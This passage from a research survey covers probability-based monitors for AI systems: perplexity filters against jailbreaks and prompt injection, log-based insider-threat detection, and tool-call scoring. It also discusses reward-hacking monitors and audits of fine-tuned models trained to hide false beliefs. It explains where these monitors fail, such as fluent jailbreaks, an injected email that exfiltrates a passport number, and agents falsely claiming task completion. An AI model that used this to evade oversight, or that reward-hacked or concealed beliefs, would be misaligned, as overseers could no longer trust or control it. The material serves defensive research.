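In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both filters against the attack by Zou and colleagues on five open models. They set each filter's threshold at the highest perplexity it measured on any harmful request without a suffix. The windowed filter caught every attack. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of attacks on one model and none on the other four.

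They then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection for testing assistants:

| Scoring model | Flagged by whole-prompt filter | Flagged by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that catches every attack and flags 8.9% of harmless prompts raises about 89 false alarms for each attack it catches. The threshold may be part of the problem, since it came from a narrow set of harmful requests instead of ordinary traffic. Jain and colleagues concluded that refusing one user in ten would be untenable. They suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

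Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and tries to evade it. With the attack tools available in 2023, only 20% of the adapted prompts passed the windowed filter, and the adapted attack worked about as well as the bare request. They noted that this result depended on the weakness of those tools.

Google DeepMind tested the filter on a different threat, indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes an agent that opens an email containing hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scored only the email, the part an attacker controls. The tests used early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro and three kinds of attack, one producing gibberish and two producing readable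 text.

For comparison, the table includes a defense that asks the model whether the material contains a prompt injection. This defense had false-positive rates of 0% for Flash and 2% for Pro, while the perplexity threshold allowed 1% false positives on harmless emails.

| Attack | Caught by perplexity, Flash | Caught by perplexity, Pro | Caught by asking, Flash | Caught by asking, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
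| Beam Search (gibberish) | 75% | 68.75% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 0% | 0% | 65.1% | 100% |
| TAP (readable) | 0% | 0% | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The filter missed readable attacks whose best versions succeeded between 82% and 98% of the time against an undefended model. Asking the model worked much better than the filter on these attacks, but none of the attackers in this test had adapted to the defenses. Shi and colleagues warn that many defenses that do well in such tests fail after small changes to the attack.

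In a comparison of window sizes, a 20-token window gave the best trade-off. It caught 81% of gibberish attacks with no false positives and 90.5% with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are for emails, and Shi and colleagues point out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. An agent that reads software repositories would probably need a much higher threshold than one that reads email, so it would miss more attacks.

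### Attacks in fluent language

In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, published an audit of six defenses against jailbreaks written in ordinary, fluent language. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models. For the perplexity filter they used 10-token windows and five thresholds, which made 3,000 records. The perplexity score did not exceed the threshold in any of them, although 346 of the records were successful attacks. (A companion rule based on token ratios filtered another 803 records.)

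A single prompt can account for up to 30 of the 346 successes, one for each combination of model and threshold. Without any defense, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Granite 4.1 complied with 56 and Phi-4 with 24.

Pratap and colleagues argue that no threshold would help, because fluent attacks score at or below the level of harmless prompts. Their experiments did not measure how often the defense refuses harmless prompts, so they don't show how many a lower threshold would block. But the defense failed completely at all five thresholds, which is consistent with the Gemini results and with the filter's original scope. Alon and Kamfonas proposed the filter for gibberish suffixes, nearly 90% of which had a perplexity above 1,000 in their measurements. They acknowledged that it fails on jailbreaks written by people.

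Perplexity may discard information in the sequence of probabilities. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, using 1,012 harmless prompts and 1,012 attacks, many of them fluent, that append a suffix to a request. They chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexities of three fluent kinds of attack. Whole-prompt perplexity therefore had to perform close to chance, and its AUROC on Llama 2 7B was 0.46.

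Their detector uses the entropy at each position in the user's text. It takes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) as a sample of normal text, and expresses each entropy H as a distance from the median of that sample, in units of its typical spread:

Z = (H − median) / spread

A running total then adds up these values but never falls below zero:

W = max(0, previous W + Z)

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. For example, suppose the median is 2 nats, the spread is 1 and the threshold is 4.5:

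| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Z | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| W | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The alarm comes at token 7. The total was last zero at token 3, so the estimated start of the suffix is token 4. No single entropy in the example is extreme, but the rise persists.

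On Llama 2 7B, the entropy detector had an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.82, while the best windowed perplexity filter had an F1 of 0.74. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number. In a test set that is half attacks, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 0.67, so 0.74 is a weak result. The entropy detector also located the attack better, with 79.6% of its alarms inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity.

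Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a slower model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. This cut calls to LLaMA Guard by 17% to 22% on mostly harmless traffic without making detection worse. All the attacks in the test had a suffix, so the results provide little evidence about prompts like those in the audit, where the hostile intent runs through the whole text.

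### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

Many unusual inputs are harmless. For example, someone may ask a mathematics chatbot about nuclear power, and the operator may want to pass the question to a general model instead of blocking it. Plain likelihood is unreliable for detecting such questions too, because it depends on length and complexity as well as subject.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a likelihood ratio between two models that the operator often already has:

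S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio of base-model likelihood to fine-tuned likelihood suggests unfamiliar input, because fine-tuning raises the probability of text from the specialist subject, while the base model approximates human language in general. For example, a mathematics problem might have a total surprisal of 60 nats under the base model and 45 under a model fine-tuned on mathematics, while a short question about the weather has 20 and 23. The weather question has the higher likelihood under the fine-tuned model, and so looks more familiar, only because it is shorter. The logarithm of the ratio is −15 for the mathematics problem and +3 for the weather question, which correctly ranks the weather question as less familiar.

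Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio on several pairs of data sets. These are the AUROCs with Llama 2 7B:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Plain likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Longer film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Five kinds of request to a voice assistant | Two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests in 150 categories | Requests outside them | 0.821 | 0.917 |
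| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row makes the ratio look better than it is. Newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences, so their total likelihood is far lower whatever their topic, and likelihood divided by length would have been a fairer baseline. In the fourth row, which is a harder test, the ratio flags 38% of the familiar requests at a threshold that catches 95% of those outside the 150 categories.

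The likelihood ratio did worse than plain likelihood on text messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings in the spam, which the base model represents poorly. When they replaced the base model with one fine-tuned on spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000. This result fits the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the method requires examples of the unwanted text.

The ratio also fails on many short questions. With a model specialized in mathematics, its AUROC for recognizing general yes-or-no questions was 0.13. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the specialized model answer each question and scored the answer instead of the question. These answers can be strange. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model divided the 30 states that have them by 50 and eventually answered 30.

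The best method of scoring the answers depended on the model. For recognizing questions about everyday physical tasks, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.988 with the mathematics model and 0.005 with a legal model. Only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above chance (0.5) in every comparison, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.99 for these two models.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) applies the ratio to detecting machine-written text, where plain perplexity wrongly flags formal human prose. It corrects the score with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on human text. With the best weighting of the two models, the correction raised the AUROC against New York Times articles from 0.838 to 0.992, but it made the detector worse at recognizing text from other generators.

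Other researchers use the model's internal activations to look for unfamiliar text. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) measured how far an input's activations lie from those of familiar examples. When the unfamiliar text came from a different data set, this distance had an AUROC of at least 0.99 with every LLaMA model tested. The model's confidence in its chosen label, which is different from the likelihood of the text, had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.94. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) has the same aim as the fine-tuned-to-base ratio but replaces the fine-tuned model with a small model of how activations change from layer to layer.

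### Scores that rank the abnormal as normal

The legal model's AUROC of 0.005 is an almost complete reversal, like the one that image models showed with house numbers. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, examined such reversals with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. In each task, one class of text served as normal and another as abnormal, and Saghir matched the two classes for length. The table gives the AUROC of mean surprisal and of two distances computed from internal activations:

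| Abnormal class | Mean surprisal | Distance in the final layer | Distance based on changes across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | 0.591 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.760 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Hate speech | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Spam text messages | 0.298 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
| Sports news, compared with world news | 0.539 | 0.924 | 0.751 |

Spam tends to have lower mean surprisal than ordinary text messages, perhaps because spam uses stock phrases and friends write in abbreviations. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC for spam to 0.702 but lower it for jailbreaks from 0.760 to 0.240.

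Zhang and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.960 for plain likelihood on the same collection of text messages. Message length may explain much of the difference from Saghir's result. Before matching, the spam in Saghir's sample was 2.3 times as long as the ordinary messages, and longer messages tend to have lower total likelihood. The two experiments also used different models, and only 30% of the messages remained after matching, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

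A score can rank texts in the wrong direction even when it is computed from useful measurements. For hate speech, Saghir trained a simple classifier on labelled examples using nine measurements of the model's activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.644 on new texts. The distance from normal examples, computed from the same nine measurements, had an AUROC of 0.444, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

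This can happen when the abnormal group is shifted but tightly clustered. Suppose normal texts have values centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and abnormal texts have values centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, both following bell curves. Ranking texts by the value itself gives an AUROC of 0.69. Ranking them by distance from 0 gives 0.38, because many normal texts lie further from 0 than the abnormal cluster does. The mean squared distance from 0 is the square of the shift plus the variance:

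- Normal texts: 0² + 2² = 4
- Abnormal texts: 1² + 0.5² = 1.25

Saghir found this arrangement in both the hate speech and the toxic chat data. To test the explanation, he moved the abnormal points away from their center until they were as spread out as the normal points. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic chat. For spam, where the abnormal points were more spread out than the normal ones, the same procedure lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636.

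The procedure cannot fix a monitor already in use, because it requires knowing which inputs are abnormal. Using a small labelled sample to decide whether high or low scores indicate abnormal inputs is more practical, but across four tasks this raised the average AUROC only from 0.575 to 0.625. An overseer also has no such sample for a kind of input that nobody has seen before.

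## Studies of activity logs and agent actions

Besides filtering an AI system's inputs by perplexity, overseers can score what a person or an AI agent does, because computers log most actions. They write each record as text, train a language model on records of normal activity, and flag new records to which the model assigns low probability. For example, nearly every daily record in the training data might include the line "files copied to removable drive: 0". If a new record has 412 in place of the 0, the model assigns that number a very low probability, which raises the record's surprisal.

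Security researchers used model probabilities to flag unusual events in computer logs years before chatbots became common. DeepLog, which Min Du and colleagues published in 2017, trained a neural network to predict the next event in a system log. In 2018, Aaron Tuor and colleagues applied language models to the text of individual log events, and LogBERT (2021) and LogGPT (2023) used newer architectures. The method needs no examples of attacks, which are rare and differ from one another, but it assumes that harmful activity is harder to predict than harmless activity.

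### An audit of insider-threat detection

Insider-threat detection looks for employees who misuse their legitimate access, for example by copying confidential files before they leave. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines such detectors using CERT, a public data set that simulates an organization's logs and includes scripted incidents.

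The main detector was Qwen3-8B, an open model, fine-tuned on 287,827 days of activity by simulated employees with no recorded misuse. It scored 42,468 days from 149 other employees. Seventy of those employees were insiders, with 1,362 incident days between them. The text for each day had profile lines, which gave the date, the employee's place in the organization and some simulated personality traits, and behavior lines, which gave counts of sessions and activities. The anomaly score was the mean surprisal per token.

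| Tokens included in the score | AUROC across all employees | AUROC within each insider's own days |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile lines only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behavior lines only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The model's predictions are the same in all three rows. Leaving the profile tokens out of the average was enough to raise the AUROC from 0.663 to 0.843.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose profile and behavior lines have the same number of tokens, so the score for the whole record is the average of the two parts:

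| Day | Profile surprisal | Behavior surprisal | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A, ordinary day | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Worker A, incident day | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Worker B, ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The whole-record score depends partly on who the worker is. It is higher for Worker B's ordinary day than for Worker A's incident day because B has an unusual job title. The behavior score ranks the incident day first.

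Identity can't be the only problem, because the whole-record AUROC is still just 0.684 when each insider is compared with themselves. The profile lines also contain calendar fields that change from day to day and probably add noise.

The usual way of computing AUROC makes such problems hard to notice. It compares every incident day with every normal day, and in this data set 99.53% of those pairs come from different people. If w is the share of pairs from the same person, then

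pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within people + (1 − w) × AUROC between people

Raising the within-person term from 0.5 (guessing) to 1.0 (perfection) would raise the pooled figure by only 0.002, because the term's weight, w, is 0.0047. An analyst reviewing one employee's alerts needs to know which of that person's days are abnormal, and the pooled figure barely measures that.

An employee's profile can affect the score even when the profile tokens are left out of it, because the model still receives the profile as input. When Angdembay paired a day's activity with another employee's profile, the surprisal of the same behavior tokens rose by 0.15 nats per token. The model had learned which behavior is typical of particular kinds of worker. This may be legitimate, since a system administrator and an accountant have different routines, but it means the same actions can raise an alarm for one employee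 and not for another.

Explaining why an alarm was raised is harder still. Researchers often pick out internal features, patterns of activation that are stronger on incident days, and remove them to see whether the score changes. Removing five such features made behavior harder to predict, but no more so on incident days than on matched normal days. The result also depends on which control edit researchers compare the removal with. They choose the most similar control, but similarity can be measured in several reasonable ways. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, researchers could remove at least 58% of the apparent effect by adjusting the similarity measure by at most 18% of the distance between two standard measures. Random adjustments of the same size mostly left the effect intact, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed the problem.

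### Perplexity on attack logs

Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, apply the method to detecting outside attackers who break into a network and stay there for a long time. Their detector, CAPTAIN, computes the perplexity of each log entry given the entries before it. A small encoder model processes the earlier entries, and a second network condenses the result into a fixed number of vectors. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters then uses these vectors to score the current entry. CAPTAIN is trained only on harmless entries.

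The test data are ten sets of logs from staged attacks, with 3.2 million entries, 5.7% of them malicious. On these logs, which had gone through very little processing, CAPTAIN's average AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.684 for AIRTAG, an earlier detector. On the short, carefully prepared entries that AIRTAG was designed for, CAPTAIN averaged 0.983 and AIRTAG 0.958.

Past context helped a little:

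| Earlier entries supplied | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 0.886 |
| 5 | 0.872 |
| 9 | 0.871 |

Otsu and colleagues suggest that the system loses useful details when it compresses a longer history into the same number of vectors. Smoothing the scores over time helped more, raising the average from 0.889 to 0.929. Attacks tend to produce bursts of suspicious entries, so averaging neighboring scores preserves a burst and flattens an isolated spike. The smoothing window includes later entries as well as earlier ones, so the method suits an analyst reviewing logs but not a monitor that has to stop an action before it happens.

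The average of 0.929 is also somewhat inflated. In one of the ten sets, harmless entries tended to have higher perplexity than malicious ones, which gave an AUROC of 0.254. Otsu and colleagues invert any AUROC below 0.5 and mark the inverted values, so they report 0.746 for this set. An overseer without labels could not know to invert it. Without inversion, the averages are 0.880 for CAPTAIN and 0.638 for AIRTAG. Correcting this one set lowers the 0.929 average by 0.049, which is more than the differences between context lengths, so those differences deserve little weight if their averages also include inverted values.

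Otsu and colleagues attribute the reversal to a large volume of harmless activity that appears only in that set. They note that a detector trained only on normal logs can flag any legitimate change, such as a software update, as an attack.

They also found that the data made detection too easy. AIRTAG's training and test files still had a plus sign at the end of every malicious line, and one of its filters depended on these labels. They removed the labels and left out the filter, but every malicious entry still contains at least one of three strings, one of which is "payload.exe". A model trained on harmless entries would likely give that name a low probability. An attacker who used programs already on the machine would leave less conspicuous entries.

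### The probability of a tool call

AI agents also produce logs, and they act by writing text. To send an email or issue a refund, an agent writes a tool call, which contains a tool's name and arguments. The probability of the call is the product of its token probabilities, given everything in the agent's context. This is the chance that the agent would write exactly the same call if it ran again from the same point, so it is useful for estimating how often rare behavior occurs.

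The product needs careful handling. Suppose an agent writes a refund call of 13 tokens:

| Part of the call | Tokens | Probability of each | Total surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Brackets, quotation marks and argument names | 10 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Order number | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Amount | 1 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The whole call has a probability of 1.7%, almost entirely because the amount is strange. Yet the mean surprisal is only 0.31 nats per token, because the punctuation is easy to predict. Averaging over only the three meaningful tokens gives 1.35 nats. *TRACER* (2026), a method for scoring agents' conversations, filters out structural and function-word tokens for this reason.

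A language model splits probability among equivalent function calls, such as those that differ only in the order of their arguments. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tests methods that parse the calls and group equivalent ones. It also tests methods that score only the meaningful tokens.

An agent's own probabilities are often unavailable, and the surprisal it assigns to its own output equals, on average, its entropy. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) therefore uses a second model, which receives the same context and scores the agent's proposed tool call. The method measures the probability of each argument value, compares the chosen tool with the alternatives, and asks the second model to judge the call as a whole. On difficult coding tasks, it separated wrong calls from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Running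 the agent repeatedly cannot replace this method, because frontier models often repeat the same mistaken call.

These results concern mistakes rather than misconduct. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) warns that models may assign high likelihood to fluent but incorrect outputs, so it uses validation runs to convert log-probabilities into estimates of success. *T-Lens* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores miss many calls to tools that don't fit the user's request.

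### Scoring a tool's reply in two contexts

Agents also depend on what their tools return. A reply may be a plain failure, or it may look correct and contradict something the agent already knows. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, try to tell these cases apart by scoring each reply x twice. S₀ is its mean surprisal given only the tool's schema, a description of the tool and its format. S₁ is its mean surprisal given the schema and the whole conversation so far. The difference is

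G = S₁ − S₀ = (1/n) ln [P(x | schema) / P(x | schema and conversation)]

where n is the number of tokens. This is a likelihood ratio in which the reference is the same model with less context. An ordinary reply should have a negative G, because the conversation makes it easier to predict. A reply that contradicts the conversation should have a G closer to zero.

They tested this with Qwen3-8B on simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop. In each task, they either replaced one reply about an order with an error message or changed the payment method or order status in it to a false but valid-looking value. They also measured how this affected the agent's next action. The agent could call one of 16 tools or reply to the customer. They calculated each tool's probability by multiplying the probability that the agent starts a tool call by the probability of that tool's name.

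| Altered reply | S₀ rose | G rose | Most probable action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| False payment method | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |

The last column leaves out tasks in which the agent's next action was already almost certain. Such tasks were common. The median entropy over the 17 actions was about 0.005 nats, out of a possible 2.83.

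The error message looks out of place even given the schema alone, while the false payment method fits the schema but conflicts with the conversation. For the false payment method, G rose in 30 of the 31 tasks where the correct value had appeared earlier and in none of the six where it had not. For the false order status, G rose in just over half of the tasks. Recognizing this error often requires the agent to combine the customer's account with the shop's policy, which the likelihood comparison did not capture.

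The false order status was the hardest error to detect and had the most worrying effect. It changed the agent's most probable action 15 times across the altered reply and the steps after it. Nine of these changes were toward a tool that modifies records, and none were toward checking the order again. After an error message, by contrast, the agent usually tried to read the order again.

Xu and colleagues tested one small model on one kind of task. They replayed a fixed sequence of actions, so they measured what the agent was likely to do next but not how the task would have ended.

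### What entropy adds to other signals of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied it in a text game about household chores. They added shortcuts to the game, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. They fine-tuned versions of an open Qwen model on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. Their monitor predicts whether the agent's next action will be bad, using a reward-hacking score computed from the model's activations, the entropy of the tokens in the agent's reasoning, and facts about the situation.

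The main performance measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

| Information used | AUPRC, any bad action | AUROC | AUPRC, explicit exploit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random ranking) | 0.530 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Activation score | 0.549 | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.769 |
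| Entropy | 0.632 | 0.601 | | |
| Activation score and entropy | | | 0.156 | 0.744 |
| All internal signals and the situation | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.137 | 0.756 |

Entropy was more informative than the activation score about bad actions in general, which include invalid and useless moves, as one would expect if uncertain agents make more mistakes. For explicit exploits, adding entropy raised AUPRC slightly but lowered AUROC, and the share of exploits among the 20% of steps with the highest scores fell from 68% to 61%. The data contain only 184 exploits, so these results don't establish that entropy helps detect deliberate cheating.

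The pooled results may have the same weakness as the insider-threat scores. The model trained on an equal mixture chose the easy grader in 22.5% of its steps, while the one trained only on reward hacking did so in 1.0%. At these rates, the mixed model accounts for about three quarters of all exploits but only 8% of the steps. A monitor can therefore do well by recognizing which model is running. The cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because it holds out episodes rather than models. Within the mixed model, the activation score reached an AUROC of 0.83 for exploits, but this was the best of several settings and is based on 39 exploits.

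Average entropy would not have identified the mixed model either, because both it and the model trained only on reward hacking had a mean of 0.465. The model trained only on reward hacking even had the higher mean activation score, so detecting a disposition to cheat is different from detecting the act of cheating.

### When an injected instruction looks authorized

A monitor could instead try to detect whether the agent internally represents an action as authorized. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) trained a readout of internal activations on pairs of tasks that differ in one fact that determines whether an action is allowed. The readout, taken just before the action, separated violations from other actions with an AUROC of 0.94.

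The method failed on prompt injections hidden in tool outputs, because injected actions tended to look more authorized than ordinary uses of the same tool. The AUROC for detecting them was 0.28 with one agent and 0.23 with another, though the second result was not statistically significant. The agents had mistaken the injected text for a user request, so their internal estimate that the action was authorized went up.

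Fayyazi and colleagues measured activations, not token probabilities, but a monitor that asks the agent whether it has permission could fail for the same reason, because the agent would sincerely give the wrong answer. Refitting the readout on labelled examples that included injections raised its AUROC to 0.92 and 0.94, so the activations contained usable information. The original readout had instead learned to detect the agent's belief that it was breaking a rule.

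Surprisal has a similar problem when the scoring model receives the same context as the agent. If untrusted text in that context contains an instruction to forward a document, forwarding it is unsurprising. A monitor could score the action again without the untrusted text and look for a large difference. But agents are supposed to act on what their tools return, so many harmless actions would show a difference too.

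### Unusual actions and harmful actions

Together, these studies only partly support the assumption that harmful activity is harder to predict. It held in nine of the ten sets of attack logs and, when the score excluded the profile lines, in the simulated workplace. The exceptions include both harmful activity that was easy to predict and harmless activity that was not.

Unusual activity is often harmless. The reversed set of attack logs is the clearest example, and an experiment by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) also supports this. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained others, then tested whether detectors based on internal activations could identify when a model was using the faulty rule.

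The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. With a Mistral model, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.964 when the rule and the correct method gave different answers and 0.926 when they gave the same answer. With a Llama model, the figures were 0.766 and 0.806. The detectors detected the unusual mode about as well when it did not change the answer. An anomaly detector should do this, but an overseer who wants to catch wrong answers would get many alarms about right ones. Johnston and colleagues also found that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

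Harmful activity is often routine. An employee who copies confidential files every week as part of the job can steal them in the same way. The false order status led an agent toward tools it uses every day. Similarly, the agent in the earlier example deletes logs habitually.

Weighting surprisal by the model's confidence can reduce false alarms where several choices are reasonable. *Graph Enhanced Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (Mbuya, Pfoser and Anastasopoulos, 2025) applies this weighting to vehicle routes. A driver at a junction may have several reasonable roads to choose from, each with a fairly low probability, so the score gives more weight to a surprising turn when the model was confident of a different one. The same problem arises when an agent chooses among equally good tools. However, the weighting can't distinguish a harmless detour from a harmful one, and it doesn't help detect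 harmful actions that the model considers probable.

### What a real deployment would have to show

The detection rates above all come from simulated insider-threat data, staged attacks on computers, or agents working in games, benchmarks or mock offices, not from a working organization's own records. Angdembay also used real logs, including authentication records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, but only to test explanations, not to measure how well the score detects misuse.

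The large advantage of simulation is that researchers know which records are bad. In a real company, analysts usually investigate only what the monitor flags, so nobody counts the incidents it misses. A convincing field test would need incidents known from other sources, such as audits of randomly chosen days or planted exercises that the monitor's builders don't know about.

A study would also need to report the detection rate at a workload that analysts can handle. For example, a company with 1,000 employees and 250 working days a year would have 250,000 employee-days to score, of which ten might involve incidents. If the scores for normal and incident days follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.843, as for the behavior lines in the audit, a threshold that flags 1% of normal employee-days would catch about two of the ten incidents. It would also raise about 2,500 false alarms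 a year, or ten every working day. Real scores may be distributed differently, so the detection rate could be higher or lower, and measuring it would require a test at a fixed threshold.

The test should report results separately for each employee or agent and compare the language model with simple rules, such as an alert for unusually large file transfers. It should also run long enough to include a reorganization or a change of software. For AI agents, the most important such change is a new version of the model. An update can suddenly change how an agent behaves, and a monitor trained on the old version's logs may then flag thousands of harmless actions when the overseer knows least about the new version.

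## Audits that compare models or estimate rare behavior

Updating a model can cause unintended changes, which developers want to find before release. Output probabilities help them identify what the latest training changed and estimate how often the model will produce a harmful output once it answers millions of queries.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Training a model on documents about baking makes it slightly more likely to write "cake" everywhere, even in a football report. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a small Qwen3 model that had learned false facts about cakes. On ordinary web text, the logit of "cake" was on average 2.94 higher than in the base model, which makes the word about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. Nobody reading the model's output would notice the change, because a word whose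 probability rises from one in a million to 19 in a million still almost never appears.

Diff Mining detects such changes by comparing the logits of the two models:

1. Take the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts and run both models on them, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, compute how much the logit of every token v in the vocabulary has risen: Δ(v) = ℓ_fine-tuned(v) − ℓ_base(v).
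3. Keep the 100 tokens with the largest Δ.
4. Count how often each token made the top 100, and give the auditor the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

Counting how often a token's logit rises across many positions filters out chance increases. The logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, while the logit of "Applied", a less relevant word, rose at 20,179. Averaging the logit differences instead gave noisy results.

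The method also works with log-probabilities. At any one position, the difference in log-probability equals Δ minus a constant that is the same for every token, so the ranking doesn't change. Diff Mining is therefore a likelihood-ratio method that computes the ratio for every possible next token instead of only the one that appeared. An auditor who can see only the five most probable tokens will usually miss the informative ones, which rank much lower.

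The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. "Chocolate" was among the top 100 tokens at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language, at 14.9%. The final list included tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

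This gives an auditor a place to start, but much work remains. "Kotlin" corresponds to a belief that reward models penalize a particular feature of the language, which the auditor would still have to discover. Kocher and colleagues also counted "math" as a match for a belief about reassuring users that math can be difficult. The results also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced words for colors, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds".

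Diff Mining also worked on models whose training never stated the trait. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences, the list included "cats" and "kitten", and for one that had learned never to say "smile", it included "selfies" and "photos". Some leads are false, though. Mixing ordinary web text into the training often made pornographic tokens more likely, perhaps because earlier training had suppressed them.

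The comparison reveals only traits that the base model lacks, because traits that both models share cancel out of the difference. The auditor therefore needs a base model that they trust and that uses the same tokenizer as the fine-tuned model.

### Are the test models too easy?

Julian Minder and colleagues developed a similar method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which compares internal activations instead of logits. They argue that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to interpret. A real assistant learns many things in post-training, so a single topic is unlikely to shift its predictions everywhere. ADL works less well when the training data also include unrelated text.

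Kocher and colleagues tested this by mixing each part of cake documents with up to two parts of ordinary text. At every ratio, Diff Mining listed more relevant tokens than ADL, and an AI agent given the list described the training more accurately. But even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the training text was about cakes.

Other evidence supports the objection. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Half learned the behavior from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools. The best tool had the model continue many pieces of raw text. It raised the agent's success rate to more than 80% on the document-trained models, but the gains on the conversation-trained models were modest. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average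 success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of document-trained models, but the rate stayed at about 34% on the comparable conversation-trained group.

AuditBench did not include Diff Mining. However, the cake model and the Llama model with 52 false beliefs both learned from documents, so the results above come largely from models of the kind that is easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the agent reach the right answer, so a list of relevant tokens may be less useful in practice than it seems.

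### Hidden triggers

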